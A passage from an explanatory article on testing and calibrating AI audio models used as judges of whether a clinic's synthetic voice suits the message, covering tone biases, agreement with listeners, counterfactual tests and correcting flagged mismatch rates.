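| People (median) | 63% | Not tested | 90% |

Gemini 3 Pro could tell the two recordings apart when it had both, but often failed to use the same information when it had only one. An audit usually supplies one recording at a time, so a clinic that relied on the matching results would trust the judge too much.

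Miller and colleagues also gave the judge two separate tests for each item: naming the emotion, and choosing the reply that fitted when told the emotion in writing. Even when Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it failed the full task 26% of the time. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion. A clearer prompt might help a judge that has the necessary abilities but doesn't combine them, but a judge that can't detect the tone needs replacing.

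People also did poorly on the single sentences. Seven students scored between 54% and 72%, and the only person to get everything right was one of the paper's authors. The correct answer depended on the emotion the researchers had asked a synthesizer to produce, and listeners evidently couldn't always hear it. The single-sentence results therefore don't show that the best judges are worse than people. The long conversations do show this, because people found them easy and every judge stayed close to chance.

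If the developer requested a worried voice but patients can't hear any worry, a clinic should treat "no worry" as the correct answer from an AI judge.

### Louder and happier voices

A judge may also detect a feature of the voice and give it the wrong weight. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges of speech quality by changing one feature at a time. The five that could compare pairs were given two copies of a recording, one 6 decibels louder. They preferred the louder copy at an average rate of 0.578, where 0.5 means no preference and a tie counts as half. People preferred it too, at 0.612. But turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech, so a developer who relied on the scores could choose a voice because its recording was louder.

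Emotional delivery also affected the scores. In the test recordings, ten people said the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, all equally loud. Human listeners chose the happy version over the neutral one at a rate of 0.407. The judges chose it at 0.531, and three of the five significantly favored it. Both people and judges tended to mark down sad voices. The comparison with people rests on only 15 listeners, but a bias toward happy voices matters for a clinic, because a judge may choose the bright reading when a developer asks which version of the scan sentence is better.

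The judges' explanations might not alert her. Loudness changed one judge's choices, but none of the explanations the researchers examined from that judge mentioned it. The explanations mostly used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody", whatever had changed in the recording.

### When a judge agreed with people

An earlier experiment had more favorable results. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, had four speech models each read 20 sentences with instructions such as to stress a word, change pace or sob. Four people and two AI judges rated the 80 recordings from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings correlated with each person's at 0.640 on average, while the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.596. The average for GPT-4o's audio model was only 0.355.

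This result is compatible with the failures above because the task was different. Chiang and colleagues gave the judge the text and the required style, so it had to check whether the speech followed that style rather than decide what tone the words called for. Many of the speech models' failures were also obvious. Some models read the word "sigh" aloud instead of sighing, which a judge could catch from the words. EMIS and the counterfactual tests remove such clues or make them misleading.

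A correlation above the human figure also doesn't mean Gemini hears the mismatch better than people do. Each person's ratings contain random error, while Gemini's score combined five attempts, which reduces its random error. If the four people were equally reliable and made independent errors, the average of any three would correlate with the fourth at about 0.70, and a perfect measure of what they agreed on would correlate with each of them at √0.596, or about 0.77. Gemini did well at 0.640, but a small panel of people would probably have done better.

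The experiment supports having a clinic ask the judge whether the synthesizer followed the instruction to speak evenly, but gives less support for asking whether an even voice suits a doubtful result. The clinic could instead ask the judge only how cheerful or sure the speaker sounds, then have its own software compare that rating with the records and the display policy.

### Testing a judge before using it

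The developer can start with about 50 sentences, each recorded in both a suitable and an unsuitable voice, and check how the judge responds when she changes one thing.

| What she changes | What a good judge does |
|---|---|
| The voice, with the words the same | Changes its rating of the tone |
| The words, with the tone the same | Keeps roughly the same rating of the tone |
| The volume of the whole clip | Keeps the same rating |
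| The order of two clips | Picks the same recording |
| Nothing that listeners can hear | Calls it a tie |

The first two tests are both necessary. In *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026) asked judges which of two recordings better fitted a description such as "whispering". Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8% of the time when both speakers said the same words, but only 36.6% when the words differed. People scored about 86% and 85%, respectively. A judge that passed only the first test could therefore fail on an ordinary mix of replies.

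Some judges also need a separate test for emphasis. Asked which of two recordings of the same words stressed a given word, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% for people. The model would be a poor choice for checking whether a voice stressed "no" or "clear" in the scan sentence.

Before the other tests, the developer should set all clips to the same overall loudness but keep the differences in loudness within each clip, because a word may be louder for emphasis. She can trim silence from the beginning and end, but should leave pauses inside the sentence.

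Reversing the order of the clips shows whether a judge favors one position. One judge in Jeon and colleagues' experiment was 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer came second. If a judge picks whichever clip comes first in both orders, the developer should discard that verdict or count it as a tie.

AI judges are often too reluctant to call ties. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), people comparing speech on qualities such as emotion and timing chose a tie 55.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 19.8% of the time. The researchers used about 300 comparisons labeled by people to find which acoustic measurements matched human judgments, then gave Gemini hints based on those measurements, which raised its agreement with people by 6.3 points. Gemini still called too few ties, but the improvement suggests that even a few hundred human labels are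 worth collecting.

Finally, the developer has to compare the judge with people, and the result can depend on which people are chosen. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) examined an AI judge of written summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. A clinic wants to know what patients conclude, so agreement with audio engineers would not be enough.

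### Correcting the mismatch rate

Even a fairly good judge can give a misleading count of mismatches. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges and people agreed more about which measures scored high or low than about the scores themselves. To estimate the true mismatch rate, the clinic needs to use clips that people have already labeled to measure the judge's sensitivity (the share of real mismatches it flags) and specificity (the share of suitable clips it does not flag).

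Suppose the sensitivity is 80%, the specificity is 90%, and the judge flags 15% of the clips. Some of those flags are correct, and others are false alarms. If θ is the true mismatch rate, p the rate of flags, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, then:

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

The first term is the mismatches that the judge catches, and the second is the suitable clips that it wrongly flags. Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges:

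θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In this example, the true mismatch rate is (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7%. Out of 1,000 clips, about 71 are real mismatches, and the judge flags 57 of them. It also flags 93 of the 929 suitable clips, for a total of 150 flags. The reported rate is about twice the true one because there are so many suitable clips that a 10% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than there are correct ones.

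False alarms can also hide an improvement. If the developer halves the true rate to 3.6%, the judge's rate falls only from 15% to 12.5%.

The denominator, s + c − 1, measures how much the judge's flags depend on whether there is a mismatch. A judge that goes only by the words flags the same sentences whichever voice reads them. If every test sentence is recorded in both a suitable and an unsuitable voice, this judge flags equal shares of the suitable and unsuitable clips, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is already unstable when the denominator is small.

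Any error in the two measured figures also carries over into the corrected rate. If the developer measured sensitivity on obvious, planted mismatches, the judge may catch fewer of the subtle ones that occur in real calls. With a true sensitivity of 50%, the same 15% would imply a mismatch rate of 12.5%. She also has to measure sensitivity on the same unit as the reported rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a figure for detecting general patterns of failure can't properly correct a rate for individual turns. Even if the judge flags nothing, it may be missing every mismatch.

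Running the judge on more clips doesn't remove this uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 mismatched clips and 100 suitable ones, and the judge then rates 10,000 new clips. With Lee and colleagues' method, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 14%. If people label 1,000 suitable clips and the specificity is still 90%, the interval narrows to roughly 4% to 10%. When mismatches are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so the clinic should put most of its labeling effort into suitable clips.

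The correction improves the total but doesn't identify which flags are right. In the example, 93 of the 150 flagged clips are false alarms, so people should listen to the flagged clips before the developer changes anything. They should also check a random sample of the other 850 clips, where about 14 mismatches remain.
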